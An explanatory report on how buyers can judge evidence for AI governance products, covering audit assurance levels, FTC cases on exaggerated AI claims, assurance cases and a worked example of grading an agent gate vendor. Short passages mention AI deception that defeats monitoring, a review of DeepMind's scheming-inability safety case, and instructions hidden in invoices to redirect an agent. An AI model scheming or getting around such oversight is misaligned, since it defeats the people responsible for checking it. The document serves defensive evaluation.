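A vendor's own engineers usually know best where its product is weak, and they can test it every day at little extra cost. But they also have the most to lose from a bad result. Self-assessment works reasonably well when a mistake would do little harm or when the vendor publishes enough for others to repeat its tests.

An auditor that the vendor hires brings an outside view and has a reputation, and perhaps a licence, to protect. But the vendor can hire a different one next year. Zeltser notes that audit firms compete for repeat customers, and that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged trust in SOC reports. Even without bribery, audits become less reliable if clients drift towards firms that ask fewer questions.

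An independent body with access to internal material can be more critical, as METR was when it found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported a claim of very low risk. A university laboratory that can see only a vendor's website can't check whether the approval log matches the payments, even though it is independent. A company can also withdraw access if it dislikes the result, unless the terms prevent that.

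Brundage and colleagues suggest several safeguards for audits of leading AI developers. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want research into ways to pay auditors without relying on the company being audited. Finally, they want a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

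### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched in January 2026 to promote such audits. The paper's main proposal is a scale of four *AI Assurance Levels* for grading how far outsiders can rely on an audit. The costs in the table are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditors could still miss | Cost |
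|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; they can query several versions of a model and see a few internal documents | Deliberate concealment; practices that differ from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; they also interview staff and see incident records, safety documents and parts of the training data | Problems in anything they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
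| 3, high | Years; they can examine any system or decision, including the models' internal workings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; they also inspect hardware and make unannounced visits | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion relies heavily on what the company told the auditor. At level 2, the auditor might repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure for one model. These checks would catch a company that published only its best results, but not one that kept a second, undisclosed model.

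Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they judged that level 1 was already achievable and that level 2 could be ready by mid-2026. Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with large investments, and they were unsure about both.

The scale is useful because it makes auditors state what they couldn't have detected, which certificates rarely include. But it grades access and effort, and nobody has yet shown how many more problems a level 2 audit finds than a level 1 audit. Researchers could test this by hiding known faults in a company's systems and sending in two teams with different access.

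Some of the people behind the proposal would profit from it. The Decoder reports that AVERI's funders include AIUC, and two of the paper's authors work at AIUC. That is a reason to examine the argument for more auditing with some care, though the funders also include employees of leading AI companies, whose employers would be audited.

### Six companies and their auditors

The White House has now persuaded several of these developers to hire auditors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the voluntary agreement that President Trump and company executives signed on 29 September 2026. Under the agreement, each company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator to check those controls, and an independent board committee to oversee everything. The accord creates no new legal duty,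 though Trump called it morally binding.

On 3 December officials met the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and set dates. CNA reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By then, it is also to announce a process for introducing controls that keep its models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies also committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by then.

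The January standards are therefore rules for the companies' own controls, not for the auditors, who will start work up to a month before the rules are due. The auditors' task isn't entirely clear either. In the accord, the outsider assesses whether a company's controls function as intended, while the December statement has the auditor "monitor model safety". An auditor could assess the controls by checking that alarms go off and staff respond. Monitoring model safety would require judging the models themselves, which takes different expertise and much deeper access.

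Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies can choose their own auditors, which creates the conflict of interest that the AVERI paper proposes to reduce. A company could comply by giving a specialist team months of access to its staff and incident records, or by hiring a firm to review its documents for three weeks.

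A signed contract on 31 December will be evidence that a company has hired an auditor. The first findings will take longer, and under the accord, auditors will report to a committee of the company's own board. Outsiders can place these audits on a scale like AVERI's only if the companies publish what the auditors examined, what access they had and what they found.

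## When is an unsupported claim unlawful?

In the United States, a vendor breaks the law if it advertises that its approval gate "stops 99% of fraudulent payments" without already having good evidence for that figure. A later test that confirms the figure doesn't undo the violation.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. It calls the evidence an advertiser must have for a claim *substantiation*. In a policy statement that its commissioners still cite, the FTC (1984) reasoned that anyone who makes a factual claim about a product implies that they have a reasonable basis for it. Buyers would trust the claim less if they knew it had no such basis, so making it without one deceives them.

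The evidence needed for a reasonable basis depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think reasonable. A few timed runs might support a claim that the gate's screen loads within a second. The 99% claim needs far more evidence, because a bank that believes it may stop checking payments itself. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards* adds that health and safety claims generally need stronger support than others, and that test results should be statistically significant at the 95% level.

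An advertiser that claims a level of proof must have at least that level. A vendor with only a few satisfied customers can't write "tests prove", even if their reports would be enough for a more modest claim.

Evidence gathered after a claim is advertised doesn't undo the violation. If the vendor advertises in March and runs its first test in June, it broke the law in March. But the FTC considers suing over a claim that has turned out to be true often inappropriate, and it may impose a narrower order if it does sue. Approval from an industry's self-regulatory group doesn't protect an advertiser either, because the FTC makes its own judgement.

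The FTC normally asks companies for their evidence in private, so a bank won't get it through the FTC. But the bank can ask the vendor for the evidence behind the 99% figure, and the vendor should already have it on file.

### Claims made to other businesses

Companies and public bodies buy most governance products. They may know a lot about software, but the vendor still needs evidence for its claims. According to a law firm's survey on the legal news site Mondaq (2026), the same standards apply to claims made to consumers and to sophisticated business buyers, and many of the FTC's recent cases on exaggerated AI claims concern sales to businesses.

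A vendor can also be liable for what its resellers say. If it writes a misleading slide deck and a consultancy shows the deck to a bank, the FTC can pursue the vendor for supplying the means of deception.

### Five settlements

The five companies in the table all made claims about safety, accuracy or compliance. The FTC brought the first four cases, and the Texas attorney general brought the last.

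| Company and product | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| accessiBe, an add-on that adapts websites for disabled visitors | It makes any website comply with accessibility guidelines within 48 hours | April 2025: pays $1 million; needs evidence for future claims |
| Evolv, scanners for schools and stadiums | They detect all weapons and ignore harmless items | December 2024: lets some schools cancel contracts; needs evidence for future claims |
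| IntelliVision, facial recognition | It has "zero gender or racial bias" | January 2025: needs reliable testing for future claims |
| Workado, a detector of AI-written text | It is 98% accurate | August 2025: needs evidence for future claims, must keep test records and must email customers |
| Pieces Technologies, AI summaries of hospital records | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 severe errors | September 2024: must explain its figures or have an auditor support them |

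None of these cases went to trial. IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the allegations in the FTC's *Decision and Order*, and accessiBe, Evolv and Workado settled on the same basis. Pieces denies any wrongdoing. The accounts of what went wrong are therefore mostly one side's allegations, though some rest on published test results that anyone can check.

### A good test of the wrong text

According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC, Complaint*, Workado's figure came from a test by students in Norway, who built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and published it with their results. They trained it on summaries of research articles, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and it scored 98.3% on academic text. Workado sold it mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday writing, and advertised that it could also recognise the output of other AI systems,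 such as Claude and Bard. The company ran no tests of its own on everyday writing or on the output of those other systems.

The students had also tested non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written pieces. Workado could have found both figures in the results it was already using.

The FTC then made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. Its April 2025 release announcing the case gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general content, but 53.2% is the share of AI-written text that the detector caught. If that figure and the 74.5% overall accuracy come from the same test, and half of the texts were AI-written, the detector must have recognised about 96% of the human-written texts (2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8). The complaint's comparison with a coin toss is fair for a marketer who wants to know whether AI text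 will be noticed, but too harsh for a teacher worried about false accusations. A coin toss would wrongly flag half of the honest students, while this detector would flag about 4%.

For buyers, the most useful part of the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC, Decision and Order* is the list of records Workado must keep when it relies on a test. The list includes the test plan, the data, the statistical analysis, and any documents on how Workado separated the training data from the test data and why the test data suits the expected use. A bank could ask the vendor of an approval gate for the same records. The order also requires evidence to be timely, and Workado must have adequate evidence each time it repeats a claim.

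Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector for independent testing. The FTC declined, saying the order already adequately addressed the problem. Workado can therefore test its own product, as long as qualified people do so objectively and with accepted methods.

### Results the companies already had

If the allegations are right, accessiBe had even less excuse. It told customers that one line of code would immediately meet 30% of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, and that its AI would meet the other 70% within 48 hours. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc. and accessiBe Ltd., Complaint*, the company's own testers found errors on nearly all the websites they tested with the product installed.

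Some of the errors would have made a site unusable. Blind visitors using screen-reading software heard a picture of steak described as brown bread on a white plate. Visitors who couldn't use a mouse got stuck in a search box or couldn't change the month on a booking form. A website complies with the guidelines only if it meets every relevant requirement, so a product could fix most of a site's problems and still leave it non-compliant. A claim that the product "reduces accessibility errors" would have been much easier to support than a claim that it "makes any website compliant".

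Evidence against IntelliVision's claims about its face recognition software was on a public website. The company submitted the software to NIST for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and the results showed that error rates differed by sex and region of birth. On one measure of accuracy, none of its algorithms ranked in NIST's top 100 in December 2023, although IntelliVision told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp., Complaint* also alleges that the company advertised training on "millions of faces" when it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those pictures.

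IntelliVision also said that a photograph or video could not fool its software. Even if 3,000 attempts to fool it had all failed, the rule of three implies that about 0.1% of attempts could still succeed, so no test could have supported such an absolute claim.

### "Fully independent" testing

Evolv supported its claims with a report from the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, which it described as a fully independent third party. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) recounts the FTC's allegation that Evolv had helped design the experiment and worked with the centre to remove unfavourable information. Ferguson was then one of the FTC's five commissioners and later became its chairman.

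According to NBC Chicago, the public version of the results ran to 25 pages and made the scanners look fairly good. A 52-page version, released by mistake through a public records request, showed that the scanners had detected 58% of knives and missed two small handguns on two attempts.

The scanners' adjustable sensitivity also made it possible to overstate their performance. The FTC alleged that at average sensitivity they didn't reliably detect guns and knives. In October 2022 a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that a scanner had reportedly missed. The school then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, according to the FTC. A vendor could truthfully report a high detection rate from one setting and a low false alarm rate from another, but no customer would get both together. Buyers of fraud monitors can guard against this by asking for both figures at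 the same setting.

The settlement in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) let certain schools cancel their contracts, but excluded those that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, bought 15 or more scanners, or ordered extra scanners after using the first for more than 45 days. These customers presumably had a better chance to find out for themselves how the scanners worked. A bank that runs a short pilot of an approval gate should therefore make sure the pilot measures something, because having run it could weaken a later complaint that the vendor misled the bank.

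AccessiBe allegedly paid a web design publication $1,900 for a favourable review that looked independent, and approved the text before publication.

### Bias and hallucination rates

Some claims are hard to test because the seller hasn't defined the main word. IntelliVision, for example, didn't explain what it meant by "bias". In his concurring statement on that case, Ferguson (2024) argued that unequal error rates aren't necessarily the best definition of bias, and that the FTC wasn't choosing a definition. But a reasonable customer could have taken the word to mean unequal error rates. Because IntelliVision left it undefined, the company had to support every reasonable interpretation of its claim.

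This reasoning could apply to many terms used in AI governance. A vendor that calls its gate "safe" or "production-validated" might need evidence for whatever a reasonable bank would take those words to mean. The vendor can reduce the evidence it needs by defining the term, for example as "held every payment above 10,000 dollars in six months of use at one bank".

Pieces Technologies advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is false or misleading output from an AI model. Texas objected that the number was probably wrong and could mislead. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product and that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries.

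To support that rate, Pieces would need about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe errors. If a clinician took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, checking them all would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. Pieces had generated enough summaries for such a test, but that doesn't show how many anyone had checked. If the rate counts errors per sentence rather than per summary, the chance of a severe error in a 20-sentence summary is about 20 times the stated rate.

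Texas called Pieces's stated hallucination rate "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, and alleged only that the company "may have violated" state law. Pieces agreed either to explain in its advertising what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. It told the HIPAA Journal that it believes it stated the rate accurately. An independent count of errors in a random sample of summaries would help resolve the disagreement. The settlement gives Pieces a reason to commission one but doesn't require it to.

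### What investors are told

Securities law protects investors, so it also covers statements that customers may never see, such as those in a stock market filing or on a call with analysts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) usually has to show that a statement was false or misleading and that it mattered to investors. Showing that the company lacked evidence for the statement isn't normally enough, though it can be for the FTC.

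Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders and said it removed the need for staff to take them. In January 2025 the SEC found that the vast majority of orders had needed human help. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine.

An approval gate with hidden human reviewers might stop as many fraudulent payments as an automated one. But its costs would rise with each new customer, which matters to investors, and strangers would be reading the bank's payment records. Developers often use human help in early demonstrations, which a McMillan LLP essay on Mondaq accepts as normal, but this becomes a problem when the audience believes the system is fully automated.

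In 2024, the SEC brought its first cases of this kind, against investment advisers that had misdescribed their use of AI. Shareholders have also filed several lawsuits in 2026 against companies they accuse of exaggerating what their AI can do.

### California's rule for the largest developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. They may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether they follow it. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

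This law does not cover the maker of an approval gate unless it also develops such models. For the companies the law does cover, the rule makes a voluntary promise enforceable in court. But it also gives them a reason to promise less or write vaguely, because a company with a weak framework can describe its compliance truthfully.

In an early complaint from February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it had complied with the law. The Midas Project can't sue under SB 53, so its accusation didn't start a court case.

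### Opinions, plans and late remedies

The FTC's evidence rule applies to objective claims. "The most elegant approval gate on the market" is an opinion, so it doesn't need a supporting study. "We are developing a fraud monitor" is a plan, which may carry less legal risk than "our monitor detects fraud", but investors and customers still need to be able to tell whether a statement describes a plan or a working product. The advertising industry's self-regulatory body has criticised companies for presenting unreleased AI features as available, for demonstrations that the product can't match consistently, and for productivity claims based on users' impressions. Its decisions have no legal force, but regulators and opposing lawyers refer to them, according to Mondaq.

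Enforcement also comes late. IntelliVision advertised its lack of bias from 2018 to 2024, and the final order followed in 2025. The court's order against Evolv came more than two years after the stabbing. Only accessiBe had to pay the FTC. A 2021 Supreme Court decision stopped the agency from using one of its main legal powers to recover money for past violations, which is why the Evolv order released schools from future payments but didn't refund earlier ones. Breaking a final FTC order is riskier. When the FTC announced the accessiBe settlement, the penalty could be as high as $51,744 per violation.

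Some critics think the evidence rule can do harm by keeping useful information from buyers. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* argues that demanding near-certainty for health claims about breakfast cereal would have been a mistake, because people would have lost little if the claims were wrong and public health would have gained enormously if they were right. This is a good argument for adjusting the required evidence to the stakes, as the FTC's own policy does. It could help the developer of a free checklist who reports promising early results, but it helps less with a weapon scanner or an approval gate, because customers who trust a false claim may drop the protection they already had.

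### Rytr and enforcement in 2026

The FTC has withdrawn at least one of its earlier AI orders. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, of giving users the means to produce fake product reviews. It set aside the resulting order in December 2025, after President Trump's AI Action Plan called for a review of past orders that might hold back innovation. The agency concluded that the complaint hadn't established a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

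Rytr's case, though, concerned what customers might do with its software, not whether the company had exaggerated what the software could do. The withdrawal therefore offers little reassurance to a vendor with an unsupported accuracy figure. The same Republican-led commission approved the final orders against accessiBe and Workado by 3 votes to 0, according to two FTC announcements. The previous, Democratic-led commission had also approved the IntelliVision order unanimously.

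FTC enforcement hadn't slowed by mid-2026. According to Mondaq, there were more than a dozen FTC cases on exaggerated AI claims in 2025, and in April 2026 Ferguson told a Senate committee that pursuing deceptive companies would help the AI market grow. But a dozen cases a year is very few for a market this size. Most exaggerated claims will probably never reach a regulator, so a vendor's clean legal record is weak evidence that its claims are true.

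## How can the evidence for one product be judged as a whole?

In this invented example, a vendor sells an agent gate, which is software that blocks actions an AI agent has no permission to take. The vendor advertises it as "production-validated, certified, blocks 99% of unauthorised actions". A bank wants to let an agent order and pay for supplies, so it asks the vendor for evidence. The vendor sends a design document, a report of a test in which the gate blocked 297 of 300 unauthorised attempts, figures from a two-month pilot at another company in which the gate flagged 12 of 40,000 actions, and the vendor's own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

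The slogan could be wrong even if all four items are genuine. To test the slogan, the bank can write down what would have to be true for it to hold, then check how much of that the evidence supports. Engineers call this kind of written argument an *assurance case*, or a *safety case* if its main claim is that a system is acceptably safe. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

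### Claims, assumptions and doubts

An assurance case starts with a *top claim*. The slogan is too vague to be one because it doesn't specify a version, customer or period, so the bank might rewrite it as "Version 4 of the gate will block at least 99% of the unauthorised actions that our purchasing agent attempts in the next six months."

The bank then divides the top claim into sub-claims that together would make it true. Each sub-claim rests on an assumption, and for each one the bank should look for a *defeater*, a doubt that would undermine the claim if it proved justified.

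| Sub-claim | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Every action goes through the gate | The agent has no other route to the payment system | An old password still works |
| The gate recognises unauthorised actions | The test attempts resemble what the agent will try | The test had no invoices split into small payments |
| The gate stops what it recognises | It keeps blocking when it is overloaded | After a crash, it releases everything in the queue |
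| All of this stays true for six months | Nobody changes the model, the rules or the agent's permissions | The model's supplier releases an update |

Finally, the bank attaches evidence to each sub-claim and explains why the evidence supports that sub-claim. People often skip the explanation. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example that presented a claim about cyberattacks and evidence for it, with no argument connecting the two. The vendor's test report is relevant mainly to the second sub-claim, and the bank would still have to argue that the 300 attempts resemble its own agent's behaviour.

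Laying out the sub-claims also shows how demanding the slogan is. The overall share of unauthorised actions that the gate blocks is

share blocked = share that reach the gate × share it recognises × share it then stops

If each of the three shares is 99%, the gate blocks only about 97% of unauthorised actions overall. To block 99%, it would need about 99.7% on each. Even if the vendor's test had proved that the gate recognises exactly 99% of unauthorised actions, a shortfall in either of the other two shares, which one forgotten password could cause, would bring the total below 99%.

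The bank can remove a defeater's cause, for example by cancelling the old password and checking that it no longer works. It can also narrow the top claim to exclude split invoices, or have a named manager accept the remaining risk and record why. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that companies can game an audit and project false confidence if nobody documents how they found and resolved defeaters.

### Five steps from the UK AI Security Institute

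The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published a method for evaluating one type of governance product. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers misuse safeguards, the technical measures that stop people from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. The method has five steps, which also suit an agent gate fairly well:

1. **State the requirements.** The developer turns a rule, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into something the safeguards must prevent. It should also name the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions. The bank might list a faulty agent, a fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice, and a dishonest employee.
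2. **Plan the safeguards.** Some block harmful behaviour, some keep attackers out of the system, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time. The gate belongs to the first group, so the bank also needs to control who can instruct the agent and to keep the gate's rules up to date.
3. **Document the evidence.** This can include attacks by skilled testers, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather the evidence or assess what the developer gathered.
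4. **Plan regular reassessment.** People keep finding new ways around safeguards.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough.** The developer writes a justification and gives it to outsiders to criticise. AISI also sees value in publishing it, with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

The vendor of the gate has done part of the third step. It hasn't named any attackers, involved outsiders in the test or planned a reassessment.

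A developer that follows these steps still has to decide what result is good enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes how a hypothetical developer could do this. Testers estimate how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. The developer then uses a model to estimate how much real misuse this effort would deter, and compares the remaining risk with a limit set in advance. After release, the developer keeps measuring, for instance by paying people to report new ways around the safeguards. If the risk gets too high, it improves the safeguards or restricts the product.

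When people will attack a product repeatedly, the effort needed to defeat it is often a better measure than the percentage of attacks it blocks. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the gate, a fraudster who can make 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the bank suspends the agent after three blocked attempts, the chance is about 3%. The same gate could therefore be adequate at one bank but nearly useless at another that allows many more attempts.

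### Can a tidy argument hide a bad product?

A vendor that writes its own assurance case already knows which conclusion it wants. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats this as motivated reasoning and warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. The vendor of the gate might test it with hundreds of attempts that it should block and never think to try splitting an invoice.

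Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that writing safety cases would also make researchers' judgement worse, because they would have to argue that a model is safe. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he predicts that an AI company that couldn't make a good case would very likely go ahead anyway, and that its staff would face pressure to make the company look good. He would prefer companies to publish *risk reports* that collect the strongest evidence for and against danger, including incidents and questions nobody can answer yet.

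Critics also worry that an elaborate argument can distract readers from a simple danger. In 2006 a British military aircraft called a Nimrod caught fire while flying over Afghanistan. The manufacturer had written a safety case for it a few years earlier. According to *DesCert* (2022), that case drew attention away from the basic requirement that fuel and sources of ignition must not meet outside the combustion chamber.

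Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was badly done, and that a proper one would have prevented the loss. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) puts part of the blame on organisational problems at the company that produced the Nimrod's safety case. The defenders may be right, but people can say the same after any accident, so the reply is hard to test. A comparison of similar projects with and without safety cases would be better evidence. *Ethical Assurance* describes the existing evidence as inconclusive. Buhl and colleagues, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, likewise find little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

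Feakins and colleagues agree with much of Greenblatt's criticism, but they blame the way AI researchers write safety cases. They say too many of these cases cover only a finished model that has passed its tests. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise in approving what the company was going to do anyway.

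Their remedy is to list hazards first and collect evidence from the start of development. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also describes listing hazards first as common practice in safety engineering. The bank's list might include a payment to a fraudster, a leaked price list, and a blocked urgent order. The bank would then notice that the vendor's 99% figure doesn't cover urgent orders.

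Another remedy is to write a *counter-case*, an assurance case arguing that the top claim is false, as Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson similarly advised developers to try to show how their system could become unsafe, according to *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020). Feakins and colleagues are wary of a related idea, the "risk case", which Britain's defence ministry reviewed and rejected. But its inventors meant it to replace the safety case, not to test it as a counter-case does.

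### What six outside reviewers found

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) try this approach on Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

Some of the problems they found were missing definitions. Google DeepMind hadn't specified how much damage counted as "severe harm", or whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. It limited the claim to "internal deployment", which could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

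Google DeepMind had argued that an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm under ordinary oversight, because people under similar oversight can't cause such harm. The reviewers disputed that premise too, citing two failures that required no stealth. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Knight Capital is a weak example, because the reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. But they cited losses of $2 billion or more from the CrowdStrike failure in Britain alone, which is enough to cast doubt on the premise.

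The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had only published it as research. They held it to the stricter standard for a release decision, which may be unfair if it was only research. They praised it for setting out its argument unusually clearly, which helped them find its faults. A tidy structure can therefore expose gaps if someone with time and a reason to disagree reads it, but can hide them if no one does.

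Greenblatt considers the objection that risk reports would demand too little of companies. If the evidence is sparse, "nobody has shown that this is dangerous" sounds like permission to go ahead, while "the company can't show that this is safe" sounds like a reason to stop. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but doubts that a poor safety case would stop them from going ahead. He suggests that a company could include a safety case in its risk report for others to criticise.

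His doubt matters less to someone buying a governance product, because a bank that finds the vendor's argument unconvincing can decline to buy the gate. The bank should still avoid relying on the vendor's argument. It can write its own, or pay someone to look for flaws in the vendor's.

### How NICE matches evidence to risk

A full assurance case would be too much work for a product that can do little harm. England's health-guidance body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), asks for more evidence when a product poses more risk. Its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018), last updated in 2022, has 21 standards and sorts products into three tiers by purpose.

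| Tier | Example | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| A | Software that manages non-clinical staffing | A successful pilot and an agreed monitoring plan |
| B | A symptom diary | The same, plus support from health professionals |
| C | Software that helps to diagnose or treat a condition | The same as tier B, plus studies of effectiveness |

Requirements also vary within tier C. For software that treats a condition, NICE asks for at least one high-quality study in which some patients use it, preferably a randomised trial. For software that only gives doctors information for later decisions, an evaluation in real use can be enough. NICE warns that an accurate diagnostic test doesn't necessarily help patients.

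Products at an early stage can join an evidence-gathering programme by meeting 16 of NICE's 21 standards. They don't yet need to show effectiveness or a successful pilot, but they do need a plan for ongoing data collection. This avoids requiring a trial's results before allowing the trial. Rough prototypes aren't suitable, because NICE assumes that the company has finished developing the product and has any regulatory approval it needs.

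The framework isn't compulsory, but NICE and the health department plan to develop a similar one for care technology. VODG, a British membership body for disability organisations, announced the plan in its notice *Developing Evidence for Digital Technologies in Adult Social Care* (May 2026).

Much of NICE's approach would transfer to governance products. Buyers could ask for stronger evidence when a failure would cause more harm, and agree with the vendor before purchase on what to measure afterwards. For AI, NICE also suggests running the product on local data without acting on its output, which it calls "silent mode". NICE wants a new evaluation if the product's purpose changes.

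The tier should depend on what the agent can do. Sorting products by their purpose would work less well, because the same agent gate might supervise an agent that books meeting rooms at one company and one that moves money at another. NICE also accepts a statement from a pilot site that the product did its job. The company that piloted the gate couldn't honestly sign that statement unless it had looked for cases the gate missed.

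Health evaluators can also compare a new product with existing care, which national guidelines often describe in detail. No equivalent description exists of how companies normally supervise agents. Evidence about a gate may also go out of date sooner than evidence about a health product, because fraudsters may study a bank's software for weaknesses. Monitoring plans for agents have little research to draw on. Mirto and colleagues mapped 262 papers on validating AI agents and found that only 14 dealt mainly with whether a system stays valid over time.

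### Grading the vendor's evidence

The table grades the vendor's evidence against the seven kinds of claim that people make about governance products.

| Claim | Evidence offered | Strongest sentence it supports | Next test needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is well designed | Design document | "The vendor has a written design that others can check" | An outside engineer looks for routes around the gate |
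| Someone has built it | Test and pilot results | "A working version exists" | The bank installs it and runs it |
| It performs in tests | 297 of 300 attempts blocked | "It blocked 99% of the attempts in the vendor's own test" | Outsiders attack the bank's own installation |
| It is in use | Two-month pilot | "One company ran 40,000 actions through it" | The bank asks that company whether it kept the gate, and why |
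| It causes the promised outcome | None | None | A comparison of losses with and without the gate |
| It conforms to a standard | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | "The vendor has a certified system for managing its AI" | The bank checks the certificate's scope and the certifier's accreditation |
| An organisation is ready to run it | None | None | A drill with the bank's own staff |

The test is the vendor's best evidence. Its 95% interval runs from 97.1% to 99.7%, so the gate may let through from 3 to 29 of every 1,000 attempts like those in the test. Barrett and colleagues recommend weighing evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They didn't put numbers on this for Google DeepMind's case because those would have been too subjective, but it is easy to do for a simple count. The test's result, 297 blocked out of 300, is about 1,700 times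 more likely if the gate blocks 99% of such attempts than if it blocks 95%, but only about two and a half times more likely than if it blocks 98%. The test is therefore strong evidence that the gate blocks more than 95% of such attempts, but only weak evidence that it blocks 99% rather than 98%.

To support "at least 99%" with 95% confidence, the vendor would need about 300 attempts with no failures, or about 775 with three failures. It would also have to report how many harmless actions the gate blocked in the test.

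### The pilot's unknown miss rate

"Production-validated" depends on the pilot, in which the gate flagged 12 of 40,000 actions. Nobody has checked whether any of the other 39,988 were unauthorised, so nobody knows what share of the unauthorised actions the gate caught. Even if all 12 flags were correct, the share could be almost anything:

| Unauthorised actions missed | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
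| 1 | 92% |
| 12 | 50% |
| 200 | 6% |

The pilot company could start to narrow this down by reading a random sample of the unflagged actions. If it read 600 and found nothing wrong, then by the rule of three, up to 0.5% of the unflagged actions could still be unauthorised. That is about 200 misses, so every row in the table would still be possible.

Reading more of the actions wouldn't support the 99% figure, because the pilot had too few unauthorised actions to test it. One miss would lower the share of unauthorised actions caught to 92%, and the company would have to read about 38,000 actions to have a 95% chance of finding a single miss. Even if it read every action and found no misses, a gate that catches only 78% of unauthorised actions would have about a 5% chance of catching all 12. The company would learn much more by planting a few hundred harmless but unauthorised requests among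 the agent's real ones.

The pilot does support a claim the vendor didn't make, that the gate rarely interrupts the agent's ordinary work. The gate raised at most 12 false alarms in 40,000 actions, or 0.03%. A buyer who worries about delays should find this valuable, provided the vendor used the same settings in the pilot as in the test.

### A claim the vendor can support

The vendor could replace its slogan with this:

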